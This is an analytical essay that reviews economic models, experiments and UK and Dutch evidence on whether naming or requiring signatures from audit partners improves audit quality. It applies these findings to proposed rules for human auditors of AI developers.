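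There is some evidence that audit firms hold partners accountable even without public naming. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, studied American audits from a period when partners' names were not public. After a client restated its accounts, firms replaced the partner on that audit and also on the partner's other audits, whose clients may not have known about the restatement. But firms with weak quality control kept poor partners in place, which suggests that public naming would add most at those firms.

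DeAngelo's argument that auditors with more clients have more to lose by covering up for one of them is less reassuring for AI audits, because there are so few developers to audit. An evaluator with three clients would be badly hurt by losing one, and has only two others to lose if it is caught covering up for that one. But people in the field probably already know who led each audit at an organisation that small, so formal naming changes little. Naming would change much more at a global accounting firm, where hundreds of partners share one brand, but DeAngelo would also expect the firm itself to be most cautious there.

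According to the PCAOB's account in the Federal Register (2016), many accounting firms objected to its proposal to name engagement partners in the United States because partners already answered to internal reviews, regulators and the courts. The board agreed that these incentives existed but argued that publicity would add a further risk to the partner's reputation. Clients' audit committees already knew who their own partner was, but now other companies and shareholders would know too. Those companies could take their business elsewhere, and shareholders could vote against the auditor. The board expected some partners to respond more than others and did not try to quantify the benefit.

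This mechanism depends on clients wanting a strict auditor. In financial auditing they sometimes do, because investors charge less for capital when they trust a company's accounts. An AI developer has a less obvious reason to hire an auditor known for finding fault, unless its insurers, large customers or regulators insist on it.

### When extra work pays

A simple calculation shows how much naming could matter to a self-interested auditor. Extra work that costs the auditor *c* is worth doing if

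$$f \times d \times q \times a \times L > c$$

Here *f* is the chance that the developer has a serious flaw, *d* is how much the extra work raises the chance of finding it, and *q* is the chance that a missed flaw is later discovered. Naming raises *a*, the chance that the individual is then blamed, and *L* is what the individual would lose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and that an extra week of testing would raise the chance of finding it by 25 percentage points. A missed flaw has a 10% chance of coming to light, and a lead auditor who is blamed for it loses $2 million in future earnings. The week costs the auditor $5,000 in time and trouble. If the lead auditor is blamed for 20% of the missed flaws that come to light, the extra week avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $2 million = $2,000, and the auditor skips it. If naming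 the auditor raises that share to 80%, the expected loss avoided rises to $8,000, and the auditor does the extra week of testing.

Now suppose that a missed flaw has only a 2% chance of being discovered. Even with naming, the expected loss avoided is $1,600. It would rise only to $2,000 if the auditor were certain to be blamed for a discovered flaw, so no amount of publicity about who led the audit would make the extra week worthwhile.

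A careless audit of an AI developer may well go undiscovered. A company that inflates its profits tends to run out of cash eventually, but a developer that skips a safety test may never have an accident, and much of the evidence stays confidential. Naming an auditor therefore has more effect where developers must report incidents, employees can safely speak up and inspectors read the files, because careless work is then more likely to be discovered.

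The auditor's calculation also excludes damage to other people, which is most of what is at stake. If a missed flaw causes $10 million of such damage on average, the extra week prevents an expected $500,000 of it. The formula leaves out conscience and professional pride too, which would lead many auditors to do the work anyway. It describes the incentive for someone who is tired, busy and under pressure to finish.

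Lerner and Tetlock's distinction between process and outcome also matters for incentives, as the same example shows. Suppose the auditor would find the flaw half the time without the extra week and three-quarters of the time with it. If a named auditor faces an 80% chance of blame for a missed flaw, however careful the work, the extra week cuts the expected loss from $16,000 to $8,000. If the extra week also produces good working papers that halve the chance of blame, the expected loss falls to $4,000. Giving credit for careful work therefore raises the benefit of the extra week from $8,000 to $12,000 without increasing the penalty.

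### How the rest of the firm responds

The calculation so far assumes that the auditor works alone. In a firm, colleagues and managers also check the work, and naming the auditor can change how they behave.

In *What's in a Name?*, Basu and Shekhar (2017) model this over two periods. A client can make life difficult for an engagement partner who refuses to give a favourable report, and a partner who gives in produces a worse audit. A second partner may notice the problem, either when reviewing the audit or after taking it over in the second period. Reporting a colleague is unpleasant for the second partner.

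If partners' names are secret, one partner's misconduct harms the reputation of both, which gives the other a reason to report it. If names are public, the harm falls mainly on the culprit, and the colleague has less reason to intervene. Naming therefore makes the engagement partner more careful but colleagues less watchful. If reporting had no downside for the colleague, naming would improve audits. With a moderate downside, naming could make audits better or worse, and in a later version of their paper Basu and Shekhar find conditions under which it makes them worse.

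They suggest that regulators could monitor audits more closely, so that a reviewer who misses misconduct also suffers, or that the firm could fine the culprit and pay the money to the colleague who reported the misconduct. Higher audit fees could also help, because both partners would have more income to protect.

Lee and Levine (2020), in *Audit partner identification and audit quality*, reach a similar result at the level of the firm. In their model, partners jointly choose how much internal quality control to have, and disclosing a partner's name makes clients more likely to learn about that partner's past performance. For any given level of quality control, disclosure gives partners more reason to do good work. But it may also give the partnership less reason to maintain its controls, which can lower audit quality overall. Whether disclosure improves audits depends critically on the amount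 of external oversight.

This result is a concern for AI auditing, which has no equivalent of the PCAOB and where signature requirements may come before inspections. Theory can't be used to determine how large the effects would be, and small evaluators may have little quality control to lose. Still, the models give lawmakers a reason to require naming the reviewer as well as the lead auditor. The PCAOB rejected that idea because it considered the reviewer's role not comparable to the lead auditor's. Illinois may do something similar unintentionally, because its audit reports must list everyone who worked on the audit.

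Naming may also affect who does which audit. In a model by Deng, Kim and Ye, disclosure informs the labour market about partners, and firms may respond by assigning them in ways that lower audit quality. Some people who wrote to the PCAOB worried that partners would refuse the most challenging audits to protect their records. The board replied that public reputations were not necessarily harmful and could be useful to investors. If AI auditors refused such work, the developers most in need of a good auditor could struggle to find one.

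### Too many warnings

An auditor can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a problem. *Does the Identity of Engagement Partners Matter?* (Knechel, Vanstraelen and Zerni, 2015) uses the statistical terms Type 1 error for the first and Type 2 error for the second. If the auditor suffers only for missed problems, the safest policy is to warn about everything.

Suppose that after finishing the work, the lead auditor believes there is a probability *p* that the developer has a serious flaw. Giving a clean report has an expected personal cost of *p* × *q* × *a* × *L*. If a false alarm costs the auditor *K*, perhaps because an annoyed client leaves, then a warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *K*. The auditor will prefer to warn when

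$$p > \frac{K}{K + qaL}$$

This example uses the earlier invented numbers, a 10% chance of discovery and a $2 million loss, and adds a $40,000 cost to the auditor for a false alarm. An unnamed auditor, with a 20% chance of being blamed, warns only if a flaw is at least 50% likely. For a named auditor, with an 80% chance of being blamed, the threshold falls to 20%. If false alarms cost the auditor nothing, the threshold falls to zero. The auditor then warns about every developer, so readers learn nothing from the warnings, and four out of five are false because only one in five developers has a serious flaw.

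Whether a 20% threshold is too cautious depends on the costs to everyone else. If a false alarm costs society $10 million by delaying a useful model, and a missed flaw costs $30 million, the auditor should warn when a flaw is at least 25% likely. The named auditor, who warns at 20%, is then slightly too cautious, and the unnamed auditor, who warns at 50%, is far too relaxed. If a missed flaw also costs only $10 million, the unnamed auditor's threshold is the right one.

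*Engagement Partner Identification* (Carcello and Santore, 2015) models an engagement partner who decides how many resources to devote to an audit and whether to report aggressively, meaning in the client's favour. In the model, a named partner gathers more evidence, so reports should become more accurate. But the partner may also report more conservatively than the firm would like. Both effects are larger in large firms. Overall, naming probably leaves partners and firms worse off and is not necessarily good for society.

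These results depend on assuming that a partner with no personal reputation at stake does what is best for the firm, so naming creates a conflict between partner and firm. Holmström's analysis instead starts with partners who do too little, which naming could correct. The firm's preferences are also a poor guide to how cautious an auditor should be, because a firm that wants to keep its client may prefer too few warnings.

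An overcautious AI auditor might report trivial lapses as "material deviations" from the developer's framework, or qualify the opinion so heavily that it commits the auditor to nothing. The risk is greatest where the client has little power over the auditor, because fear of losing the client discourages warnings. A reform that removed this fear and also named the auditor would therefore encourage caution in two ways. A fair record of an auditor's work would count false alarms as well as missed flaws, but false alarms are harder to identify because a developer that delays a model after a warning may never find out whether the warning was justified.

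### Protecting last year's report

Concern for reputation can also make an auditor less honest. *The Auditor's Slippery Slope* (Corona and Randhawa, 2010) analyses a two-period game between a manager and an auditor, in which the market judges the auditor's reputation. An auditor who missed a problem in the first period may discover it in the second. Reporting it would reveal the earlier failure, so the auditor may stay silent to protect their reputation.

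In an invented example, a lead auditor certifies in 2028 that a developer followed its safety framework, then learns in 2029 that a required safeguard had been switched off all along. The mistake has a 10% chance of coming to light if the auditor stays silent, and is certain to if the auditor reports it. For an unnamed auditor, the expected cost is $400,000 for reporting the mistake and $40,000 for staying silent. For a named auditor, the figures are $1.6 million and $160,000. Because naming quadruples both costs, it also quadruples the expected saving from silence, from $360,000 to $1.44 million.

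A heavier penalty for concealment would make honesty more attractive, and so would leniency towards auditors who correct themselves. If admitting the mistake cost the named auditor $100,000 instead of $2 million, honesty would have an expected cost of $80,000 and be the better choice. A new lead auditor, with no earlier report to defend, would not face the temptation to conceal the mistake.

When the PCAOB adopted its naming rule, it acknowledged a related risk that some partners might avoid challenging a client's aggressive accounting to protect their own reputations. Partners face this choice more often when they report repeatedly. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would report on a very large developer at least every six months, and each new report could expose a mistake in an earlier one that the same partner signed.

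## Experiments that compared named and unnamed judges

Studies of new laws can't easily show whether naming makes auditors more careful, more lenient or more defensive, because governments usually introduce such laws alongside other reforms. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who gives their name. The two groups should then differ on average only in that respect, so naming probably explains any large difference in their work. Experimenters can also plant errors and count how many people find them, which is impossible in studies of real accounts. But participants usually have little to gain or lose.

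### Auditors who expected to answer for their work

In *Accountability and auditors' materiality judgments*, DeZoort, Harrison and Taylor (2006) asked auditors to judge materiality, the size below which an error in the accounts does not matter. One group was anonymous, another expected a review of their answers, a third had to justify them, and a fourth expected feedback on them. The auditors who had to justify their answers or expected feedback made more cautious judgements than the other two groups, and their answers varied less. A later experiment with 84 auditors found the same pattern.

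Auditors who only expected a review could be identified, but this affected their answers less than having to explain them. This suggests that a signature would have more effect if the lead auditor also had to write down the reasons for the main judgements. But the materiality judgements had no correct answer, so the cautious auditors may have been protecting themselves rather than thinking harder.

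Cianci, Houston, Montague and Vogel (2017) tested naming more directly in *Audit partner identification*. They asked partners how much a company should reduce the recorded value of an asset. Identified partners made judgements more favourable to the client's reported profit than unidentified partners did. Identification seemed to weaken partners' commitment to their profession and, through that, to the public. This explanation is less secure than the difference in judgements because it relies on what partners reported about themselves.

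Other researchers have run small laboratory markets in which participants play assigned roles and earn money. In a market run by Brown, Gissel and Vitalis (2018), named partners reported less aggressively and more accurately than unnamed ones. They also accepted riskier clients, which is some evidence against the worry that named auditors would avoid difficult audits.

Blay, Gooden and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of an auditor identity disclosure requirement on audit quality*, used an experimental market to separate the effect of naming auditors from the effect of having them sign. Misreporting fell when the auditor's name was public, and fell further when the auditor also had to sign. They traced these effects to participants who had scored as more sensitive to social norms on an earlier questionnaire. A signature requirement might therefore have the least effect on auditors who care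 little about social norms, the group most likely to worry a regulator.

The sums in these markets are tiny. *Experimental Examination of Audit Reporting Standards Data* describes a newer experiment of this type, in which the researchers raised the penalty for misreporting from $0.05 to $0.25. Someone who reports honestly when a few cents are at stake may behave differently when a client that provides half the office's revenue threatens to leave.

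Reputation does not always improve audits, even in laboratory experiments. Mayhew (2001) found that auditors built a reputation for quality when the market rewarded their effort immediately, but did so less when the reward came late. Brozovsky and Richardson (1998) found that poor information about audit performance weakened the incentive to build such a reputation. Both problems would be severe in AI auditing, where careless work may never be discovered.

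### Investors who saw a partner's name

Naming an audit partner can threaten the partner's reputation only if somebody reacts to the name. Lambert, Luippold and Stefaniak (2018), in *Audit Partner Disclosure*, showed 225 people with investment experience the financial results of five invented companies. One company was better than the rest on every measure, and another had just restated its accounts. The same firm had audited both, and some participants, chosen at random, could also see that the same partner had led both audits.

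Of those who saw only the firm's name, 76.9% chose the best company as a long-term investment, compared with 64.1% of those who also saw the partner's name. Those who saw the partner's name also thought the best company more likely to restate its accounts within three years (6.99 on an 11-point scale, against 5.68). They blamed the partner slightly more for the restatement that had already happened, but did not blame the audit firm noticeably less. Naming the partner may therefore increase the blame on the partner without reducing the blame on colleagues.

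The evidence on investment choices is fairly weak. Lambert and colleagues excluded 68 people who answered wrongly when asked whether they had seen a partner's name. Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, since noticing a name and noticing its absence may take different kinds of attention. The gap in investment choices is also statistically significant at the usual 5% level only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction. Testing for an effect in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.09. The difference in expected restatements is much less likely to be due to chance.

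The experiment also made the shared partner easy to notice by putting the name in the same table as the results. American audit firms used a separate form when they began disclosing partners' names in 2017. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) reported that the new disclosures did not yet appear to have a broad effect on investors.

If readers of AI audits reacted as these investors did, an accident at one developer would lead them to doubt the lead auditor's reports on other developers. This could be unfair, because the investors knew of one bad outcome but not whether the partner had caused it. It would still give the auditor a reason to be careful.

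An early conference version of the research, also called *Audit Partner Disclosure*, proposed that naming a partner could tie the partner's reputation to the client's. An auditor publicly associated with one developer would then suffer from any bad news about it, and so might be reluctant to report some of it. This might help explain why the identified partners studied by Cianci and colleagues favoured the client, although that study's data suggested a different reason.

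### Scientific reviewers who signed their reviews

Medical journals have run larger experiments on peer reviewers doing their normal work. Like auditors, peer reviewers give expert judgements on other people's work. But a review takes hours rather than months, the author does not choose or pay the reviewer, and a reviewer who misses a serious flaw rarely suffers for it.

*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal. The researchers picked two reviewers for each submitted paper and asked one, chosen at random, to reveal their identity to the paper's authors. Walsh and colleagues published a similar trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* in 2000.

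A later BMJ trial, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010), tested the effect of publicity. Every reviewer signed a review for the manuscript's authors to see, but the researchers told about half of the reviewers that their signed reviews might also appear online.

In all three trials, editors or trainee editors scored the reviews from 1 to 5 without knowing which group each reviewer was in. They considered, for example, whether the reviewer had examined the paper's methods and supported each criticism. The researchers decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.4 points would not matter to an editor.

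| | BMJ, 1999 | *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2000 | BMJ, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 226 | 358 | 471 |
| Comparison | Named to authors vs anonymous | Named to authors vs anonymous | Possibly posted online vs named to authors only |
| Quality score | 3.09 vs 3.06 | 3.35 vs 3.14 | Difference of 0.04 |
| Time spent | Similar | 24 minutes longer if named | 25 minutes longer if possibly online |
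| Leniency | Slightly more if named, possibly by chance | 18% vs 33% recommended rejection | 62% vs 57% recommended acceptance, possibly by chance |
| Refusals | 35% vs 23% | 24% declined or did not reply, before random assignment | 55%, before reviewers learned their group |

None of the differences in quality reached 0.4 points, and all three trials were precise enough to make a true effect of that size unlikely, though only just in the psychiatry trial. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals*, combined the results of randomised trials, excluding the 2010 trial because all its reviewers signed. They found that naming reviewers improved reviews by 0.14 standard deviations. Scores in the 1999 trial had a standard deviation of about 0.7, so this is roughly 0.1 points on the five-point scale, a quarter of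 the 0.4 points the journals considered worthwhile. They also found no clear effect of naming on reviewing time in the trials that measured it.

A high score means that a review is thorough and constructive, but not necessarily that it is right. In a 1998 trial, Godlee and colleagues came closer to testing what matters in an audit by sending BMJ reviewers a paper containing deliberate errors. According to van Rooyen and colleagues, 221 reviewers commented on the paper, and those whose names would be revealed to its authors found no more errors than those who stayed anonymous.

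Adding an expert seems to help more. In two trials at a Spanish medical journal, Bruce and colleagues found that an additional reviewer with statistical training improved the finished papers by 0.58 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because this figure is for the quality of papers and the 0.14 figure is for the quality of reviews. Still, Illinois might gain more by requiring the lead auditor to understand AI safety, which its act does not do, than by requiring a signature.

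Newer research has not changed the overall findings much. *The academic impact of Open Science* (2025) concludes that naming reviewers generally has neutral to positive effects on quality. Some of the positive evidence comes from journals where signing is optional. At one publisher, signed reviews were on average 15% longer, but people who write a good review may simply be more willing to sign it. *The present and future of peer review* recommends randomised trials for this reason, but warns that the people who agree to join one may not be typical.

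### Leniency depends on who learns the name

Reviewers whose names went to the authors were more lenient overall. Bruce and colleagues found that naming reviewers reduced their odds of recommending rejection by 44%. If anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting 40% of papers, named ones would recommend rejecting about 27%. The results varied a lot between trials, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

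Reviewers have reasons to fear the authors they criticise. *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine*, by the journal's editors, reports that most reviewers of its research articles chose not to sign their reviews, and that perhaps the most common reason was "S/he reviews my grants." Reviewers were also more likely to sign positive reviews.

The models of auditing predicted the opposite problem, that named auditors would be too cautious. The effect of naming probably depends on who learns the name and what they can do about it. Signing a review exposes the reviewer to an author who may want revenge, while missing a flaw still has few consequences. An audit client already knows who the auditor is, so publishing the name gives the client no new way to retaliate. The 2010 trial fits this explanation, since all the authors knew who had reviewed their papers, and the prospect that the reviews might be published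 made no clear difference to how lenient reviewers were.

An AI developer also knows its auditors, whether or not the public does, so the pressure that made signed reviews more lenient exists in AI audits even without a naming rule. Publishing auditors' names would not stop the developer from replacing an auditor who finds too many problems.

The trials also show why a developer should not rate its own auditor. A public record based on clients' satisfaction would reward lenient auditors. In the 1999 trial, authors scored the reviews they received before learning whether the BMJ would publish their papers. They gave an average of 3.20 to reviews that recommended publication and 2.65 to those that recommended rejection. Editors scored the two kinds almost equally, at 3.14 and 3.04.

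No reviewer in these trials depended on an author for future income or risked losing a licence over a careless review. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat involved working auditors and real clients, but it changed who chose and paid the auditors rather than whether they were named.

### People who refuse to be named

In the 1999 trial, 44 of the 125 reviewers first asked to be identified declined to review, compared with 29 of the 125 first asked to review anonymously. The true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 24 percentage points. Only nine of the 44 said they declined mainly because they opposed open review. The 55% refusal rate in the 2010 trial is harder to interpret because every reviewer heard about the possible publication before deciding whether to review, so there was no comparison group.

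Refusals also limit what the trials can show about quality. Van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that reviewers who agree to take part knowing that their signed review might go online may already be more careful than most. If a naming rule works mainly by driving away careless people, a trial that recruits only those willing to be named will not detect the benefit. The psychiatry trial provides some evidence that reviewers who refuse to be named write worse reviews. Those who had refused to sign continued to review anonymously and scored 2.78 on average, compared with 3.14 for the anonymous reviewers who had agreed to take part.

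A signature requirement could therefore improve AI audits by changing who does them, even if it changed nobody's behaviour. Auditors would probably refuse to sign less often than reviewers, because auditors are paid for the work and reviewers are not. But few people are qualified to lead an AI safety audit, and some might refuse for good reasons, such as fear of threats or of being blamed for a developer's deception. The harm from losing even a few of them could outweigh the benefit of requiring signatures.

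## Signature rules in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The participants in these experiments had little to lose, whereas a partner who audits a listed company has a career at stake. When European countries began requiring partners to sign audit reports in their own names, researchers could compare real audits from before and after the change. A study of the UK found signs of better audits, but a study of the Netherlands found no substantial change.

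### What the rules require

Article 28 of *Directive 2006/43/EC* (2006), the EU's law on company audits, requires at least the "statutory auditor" who did an audit on a firm's behalf to sign the firm's report. A statutory auditor is a person whom a national authority has approved to carry out audits.

In exceptional circumstances, a member state may exempt the signature from publication if publishing it could put someone in immediate and serious danger. The authorities must know the signer's name in every case. *Article 28 Audit reporting*, the text the EU first adopted, already contained the rule and the exception. A 2014 revision added that when several firms audit a company jointly, someone must sign for each firm. The directive is still in force, and EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, has a consolidated version dated 18 March 2026.

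Most EU countries already required personal signatures when the EU was drafting the directive. In the UK, however, partners signed in the name of the firm, so shareholders usually could not tell from the report who had led the audit. The *Companies Act 2006* (2006) changed this by requiring the firm to identify a "senior statutory auditor", who signs "in his own name, for and on behalf of the auditor". The phrase "for and on behalf of the auditor" makes clear that the opinion still belongs to the firm. The Illinois act requires the lead auditor to certify the results but has no such wording.

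British law also requires the signer to be personally eligible to audit the company. *The Statutory Auditors (Delegation of Functions etc) Order 2008* (2008) made the Auditing Practices Board, which then set British auditing standards, responsible for guidance on who the senior statutory auditor should be. The board equated the role with the engagement partner. A British firm therefore can't easily appoint a signer who did little of the work, as an Illinois audit firm could.

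Under *Companies Act 2006, Section 504* (2006), signing the report or being named in it does not add to a partner's civil liability, so any effect of the British rule cannot have come from a new threat of lawsuits. After Brexit, Parliament's drafters removed a reference to EU standards from this section but kept the signature rule.

Every published copy of the report must state the signer's name. If a company unlawfully omits it, the company and any officer at fault face a fine, currently up to £1,000. A company may omit the name if it decides, on reasonable grounds, that publication would create a serious risk of violence or intimidation, and gives the government the name and notice of its decision. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, also expects an auditor who wants to leave the name out of a listed company's report to discuss the threat with those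 who oversee the company.

British auditors had reason to want an exception. In 2003, Deloitte stopped auditing Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company, after animal-rights activists targeted the firm. The PCAOB nevertheless refused an exception in its own naming rule, because American companies had long disclosed the names of their executives and directors with no sign that this put them in more danger. The British exception is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's exemption for IVO partners, and it could protect a threatened AI auditor without hiding other auditors' names.

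### The British debate over signatures

Investors and auditors in the UK had argued about signatures for at least a decade before the law changed. In 1996 the Auditing Practices Board surveyed auditors and users of their reports, and concluded that there was too little support for a new rule. A forum convened by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), a professional body, took up the question again in 2005. A working party of nine people, four from audit firms and one from a fund manager, set out both sides in ICAEW's *Shareholder involvement* (2005). Users of financial statements favoured signatures, while auditors and companies that prepared accounts thought the disadvantages outweighed the benefits.

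Supporters argued that partners would take more care if their names were visible. They pointed out that company directors already signed the accounts in their own names, and that publishing the partner's name would let shareholders check that firms replaced partners every few years. Investors also worried that a panel inside the firm could overrule the engagement partner, who might then sign an opinion in the firm's name that they would not sign in their own. If so, a signature rule would strengthen the partner's position against colleagues as well as the client.

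The auditors replied that naming one person misrepresents how a firm reaches its opinion. On a listed company's audit, an independent partner takes part in all significant judgements, and most firms require the team to consult a panel of senior partners on difficult questions. The auditors believed that a partner who signs for the whole firm already has every reason to be careful, because a mistake harms the other partners. They argued that a named partner might consult colleagues less, which would make the audit worse.

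They also feared that partners would avoid high-risk clients. If a company collapsed, people might blame the partner who had signed its audit report, even if that report had warned of problems. Some expected fewer people to want to become audit partners.

Audits are collective work, as the objection holds, but it doesn't follow that signatures are useless. The investors were worried about a panel being able to overrule the partner. The objection may be stronger for AI audits, where the lead auditor could be an expert on cybersecurity who has to rely on colleagues for everything about biological weapons. That is a reason to record who was responsible for which judgement, as the template for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act does, and to keep a signature "on behalf of" the organisation.

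The working party had little power over the result, because the draft directive already required signatures and the British government saw almost no chance of changing it. The working party recommended the signature rule, along with some protections. Engagement letters, the contracts between auditors and their clients, would explain how the audit firm consults internally and state that claims could be brought only against the firm. The chair of a company's audit committee would report that the committee had formed a view on the firm's consultation procedures. Accountancy Age's *Partners should sign audit personally, DTI told* reported that the forum agreed on the proposal and others, including publishing engagement letters.

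The UK adopted its signature rule largely because the EU required it, so the timing had less to do with the state of British auditing. This makes the UK more useful to researchers, because a country that adopts such a rule after its own auditors have failed will probably see audits improve anyway, as everyone becomes more careful. But the EU directive also required other reforms alongside signatures, such as public oversight of auditors.

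### Better results in the UK

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the signature rule. In the first year of signed reports, abnormal accruals fell significantly, and companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold. Auditors issued more qualified opinions. Reported profits became more closely related to share returns, as one would expect if investors trusted the figures more. Audit fees also rose significantly.

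Carcello and Li compared the British companies with matched companies in the United States and in other European countries in both periods, to check whether the same changes were happening elsewhere. They describe the results as "generally consistent" with improved audits in the UK. American partners did not sign their reports in either period, so the American companies show what happened without a signature rule, but under different laws and a different regulator. The other European companies had a legal environment closer to the UK's, and many already had signed reports, so their audits should not have changed because of a new signature.

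Carcello and Li suggest four ways accountability could have produced these results, which Posner reproduces in *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*. The partner's team might do more work, gather more persuasive evidence, think harder about it, or report more cautiously. Asare, Trompeter and Wright had earlier found that accountable auditors examined a wider range of evidence, which improved their performance, while doing more of the same procedures did not. Tan and Kao found that accountability helped only people who had both the relevant knowledge and good problem-solving ability. Carcello and Li consider this encouraging, because audit partners have both. A lead auditor in Illinois might not, since the act does not require that person to understand AI safety.

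According to the press report that Posner summarises, the study does not establish that signatures caused the changes. Every one of them has another plausible explanation:

| Measure | Change in the UK | Explanation if signing improved audits | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | Fell | Auditors rejected more doubtful estimates | Companies made fewer unusual write-downs as the financial crisis eased |
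| Meeting an earnings threshold | Fell | Auditors stopped companies from adjusting their profits | The recession put the threshold out of reach |
| Qualified opinions | Rose | Auditors were more willing to upset clients | More companies had serious problems, or auditors were protecting themselves |
| Informativeness of profits | Rose | Investors could rely more on the accounts | Panic had less influence on share prices |
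| Audit fees | Rose | Auditors did more work | Auditors charged more for taking a risk |

Of these changes, the rise in qualified opinions is the hardest to explain by better accounts, because auditors have less to object to when a company corrects its accounts.

The fee increase could reflect more thorough audits or just more expensive ones. If a firm raises its fee for a 5,000-hour audit from £500,000 to £540,000, the client may be getting 400 extra hours of checking, or the same 5,000 hours from a partner who charges more because the job is riskier. Data on hours, unlike data on fees, would show which explanation is right.

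### The financial crisis

The timing of the British rule is a serious problem for these comparisons. The rule applied to financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008, according to ICAEW's *audit related provisions*. A company whose financial year runs from January to December had its first signed report for 2009. A company whose year starts on 1 April began its 2008 financial year five days too early for the rule to apply, so its first signed report covered the year to March 2010. For both companies, the last year without a signature included the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 and the panic that followed.

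The comparison is between 2008, the worst of the financial crisis, and 2009, its aftermath. Companies that wrote off large sums in 2008 had unusual accruals that year, so a return to normal in 2009 would look like better auditing. The British economy also shrank much more in 2009 than in 2008, so some companies may have missed their profit targets simply because they sold less.

Comparing with matched companies abroad does much to control for the crisis, which affected them too, but it does not control for anything that happened mainly in the UK. For example, the pound lost roughly a quarter of its value against other major currencies between mid-2007 and early 2009, which changed the reported sales of British companies with foreign business. Changes in sales are an input to the model researchers use to estimate abnormal accruals.

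Another difficulty is that the Companies Act also changed auditors' legal liability. It criminalised knowingly or recklessly issuing a misleading audit report, and that offence took effect at about the same time as the signature rule. A partner who became more careful in 2009 may have been thinking about prosecution rather than the signature. The Act also let auditors agree with clients to limit the damages they would have to pay, which could have made them less careful. Comparisons with France or the United States cannot separate the effect of the signature from the effects of these other British changes.

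### No clear change in the Netherlands

The Netherlands also had no tradition of partners signing reports, and it adopted its signature rule at least two years before the UK did. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, compared Dutch audits before and after the rule, and compared both with audits in the UK, where partners were not yet signing. They found no substantial change in audit quality with any of the measures or sampling methods they used.

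Blay and colleagues tested their study's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, because a study with too little data can miss one. The tests suggested that signatures had no effect large enough to matter much in practice, which supports the many practitioners who had said that signatures would make no difference.

The power tests are better at excluding large effects than small ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chance differences between companies typically shift a study's estimate of abnormal accruals by 0.5% of assets. The study would detect a reduction of 1.5% of assets from signing about 85% of the time, but a reduction of 0.5% only about 17% of the time.

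If another country had four times as many companies, chance would typically shift the estimate by only 0.25%, and a study there would detect the same 0.5% effect about half the time. Signatures could therefore have had the same modest effect in both countries even if only the study of the larger country detected it.

Signatures may also have worked differently in the two countries. The Netherlands has a smaller business community than the UK, so Dutch investors and audit committees may already have known more about who led each audit, in which case they would have learned less from the rule. This is a guess, but if it is right, the Dutch result is a better guide to AI auditing, where only a few organisations do the work and many people in the field know each other.

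The probabilities in the example also account only for chance differences between companies, but national events are a larger worry. If abnormal accruals in one country often move by half a percentage point relative to those in another, for reasons unrelated to auditing, then the British improvement and the lack of change in the Netherlands could both be coincidences. Reducing this risk would require studying more countries that adopted the rule in different years, rather than more companies in each country.

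### Analysts' forecasts

Another way to test the rule is to check whether stock analysts' forecasts of company profits became more accurate, as they might if auditors do not let managers manipulate the figures.

Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, compared British companies with companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, which had introduced signatures at least two years before Britain did. Relative to the other three countries, more analysts followed British companies in the two years after the British rule than in the two years before it, their forecasts were more accurate, and they disagreed less. Liu attributes part of the improvement to better audits.

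In a second paper, *Economic Consequences of Implementing the Engagement Partner*, Liu (2017) found smaller forecast errors and less disagreement both in 2008–2010 and over the longer period 2004–2014. Information asymmetry, the gap between what different investors know about a company, also fell. These results held when Liu compared the UK with a control group. The two papers appear to be by the same researcher and study the same rule, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

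Forecast accuracy is an even more indirect measure than abnormal accruals, and a lenient auditor can improve it. If analysts forecast a profit of 50p a share and the true figure is 40p, the error is 10p, but it falls to 1p if the auditor lets managers report 49p. Carcello and Li found that fewer British companies met an earnings threshold, which makes leniency a less likely explanation for the UK, but analysts' errors alone could not rule it out.

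From 2010, worries about government debt in the eurozone also made company profits harder to predict in the comparison countries, at least for banks and businesses that sold to southern Europe. If forecasts for French, German and Dutch companies got worse, British forecasts would seem to improve by comparison even if they stayed the same. Adding more years of data usually makes a study more convincing, but in this case it would also include more of the eurozone crisis.

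The later years include another British reform. From 2013, auditors of many large listed companies had to describe the main risks they had examined and how they had dealt with them. *Impact of Auditor Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs* (Reid, Carcello and colleagues, 2019) found that this reform was associated with a significant fall in abnormal accruals. A study that runs to 2014 could therefore attribute to the signature an improvement that came from the expanded reports.

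### What the two countries suggest together

A large benefit wherever partners have to sign is hard to reconcile with the Dutch study, but all of this research is compatible with a small benefit or none. The British improvement deserves some weight because it covers several measures and mostly holds up in comparisons with other countries, but its timing keeps it from being strong evidence about signatures. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, a later study of the United States, still describes the findings from other countries as mixed.

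The results are also somewhat reassuring about the harms that British auditors predicted. If named partners had stopped consulting their colleagues and this had seriously damaged their work, audit quality should have fallen, but the studies found no such fall in either country. They provide less evidence about whether partners turned down risky clients or left the profession, because these effects could take years to appear and a company that struggles to find a good auditor does not necessarily have worse accounts in the first year.

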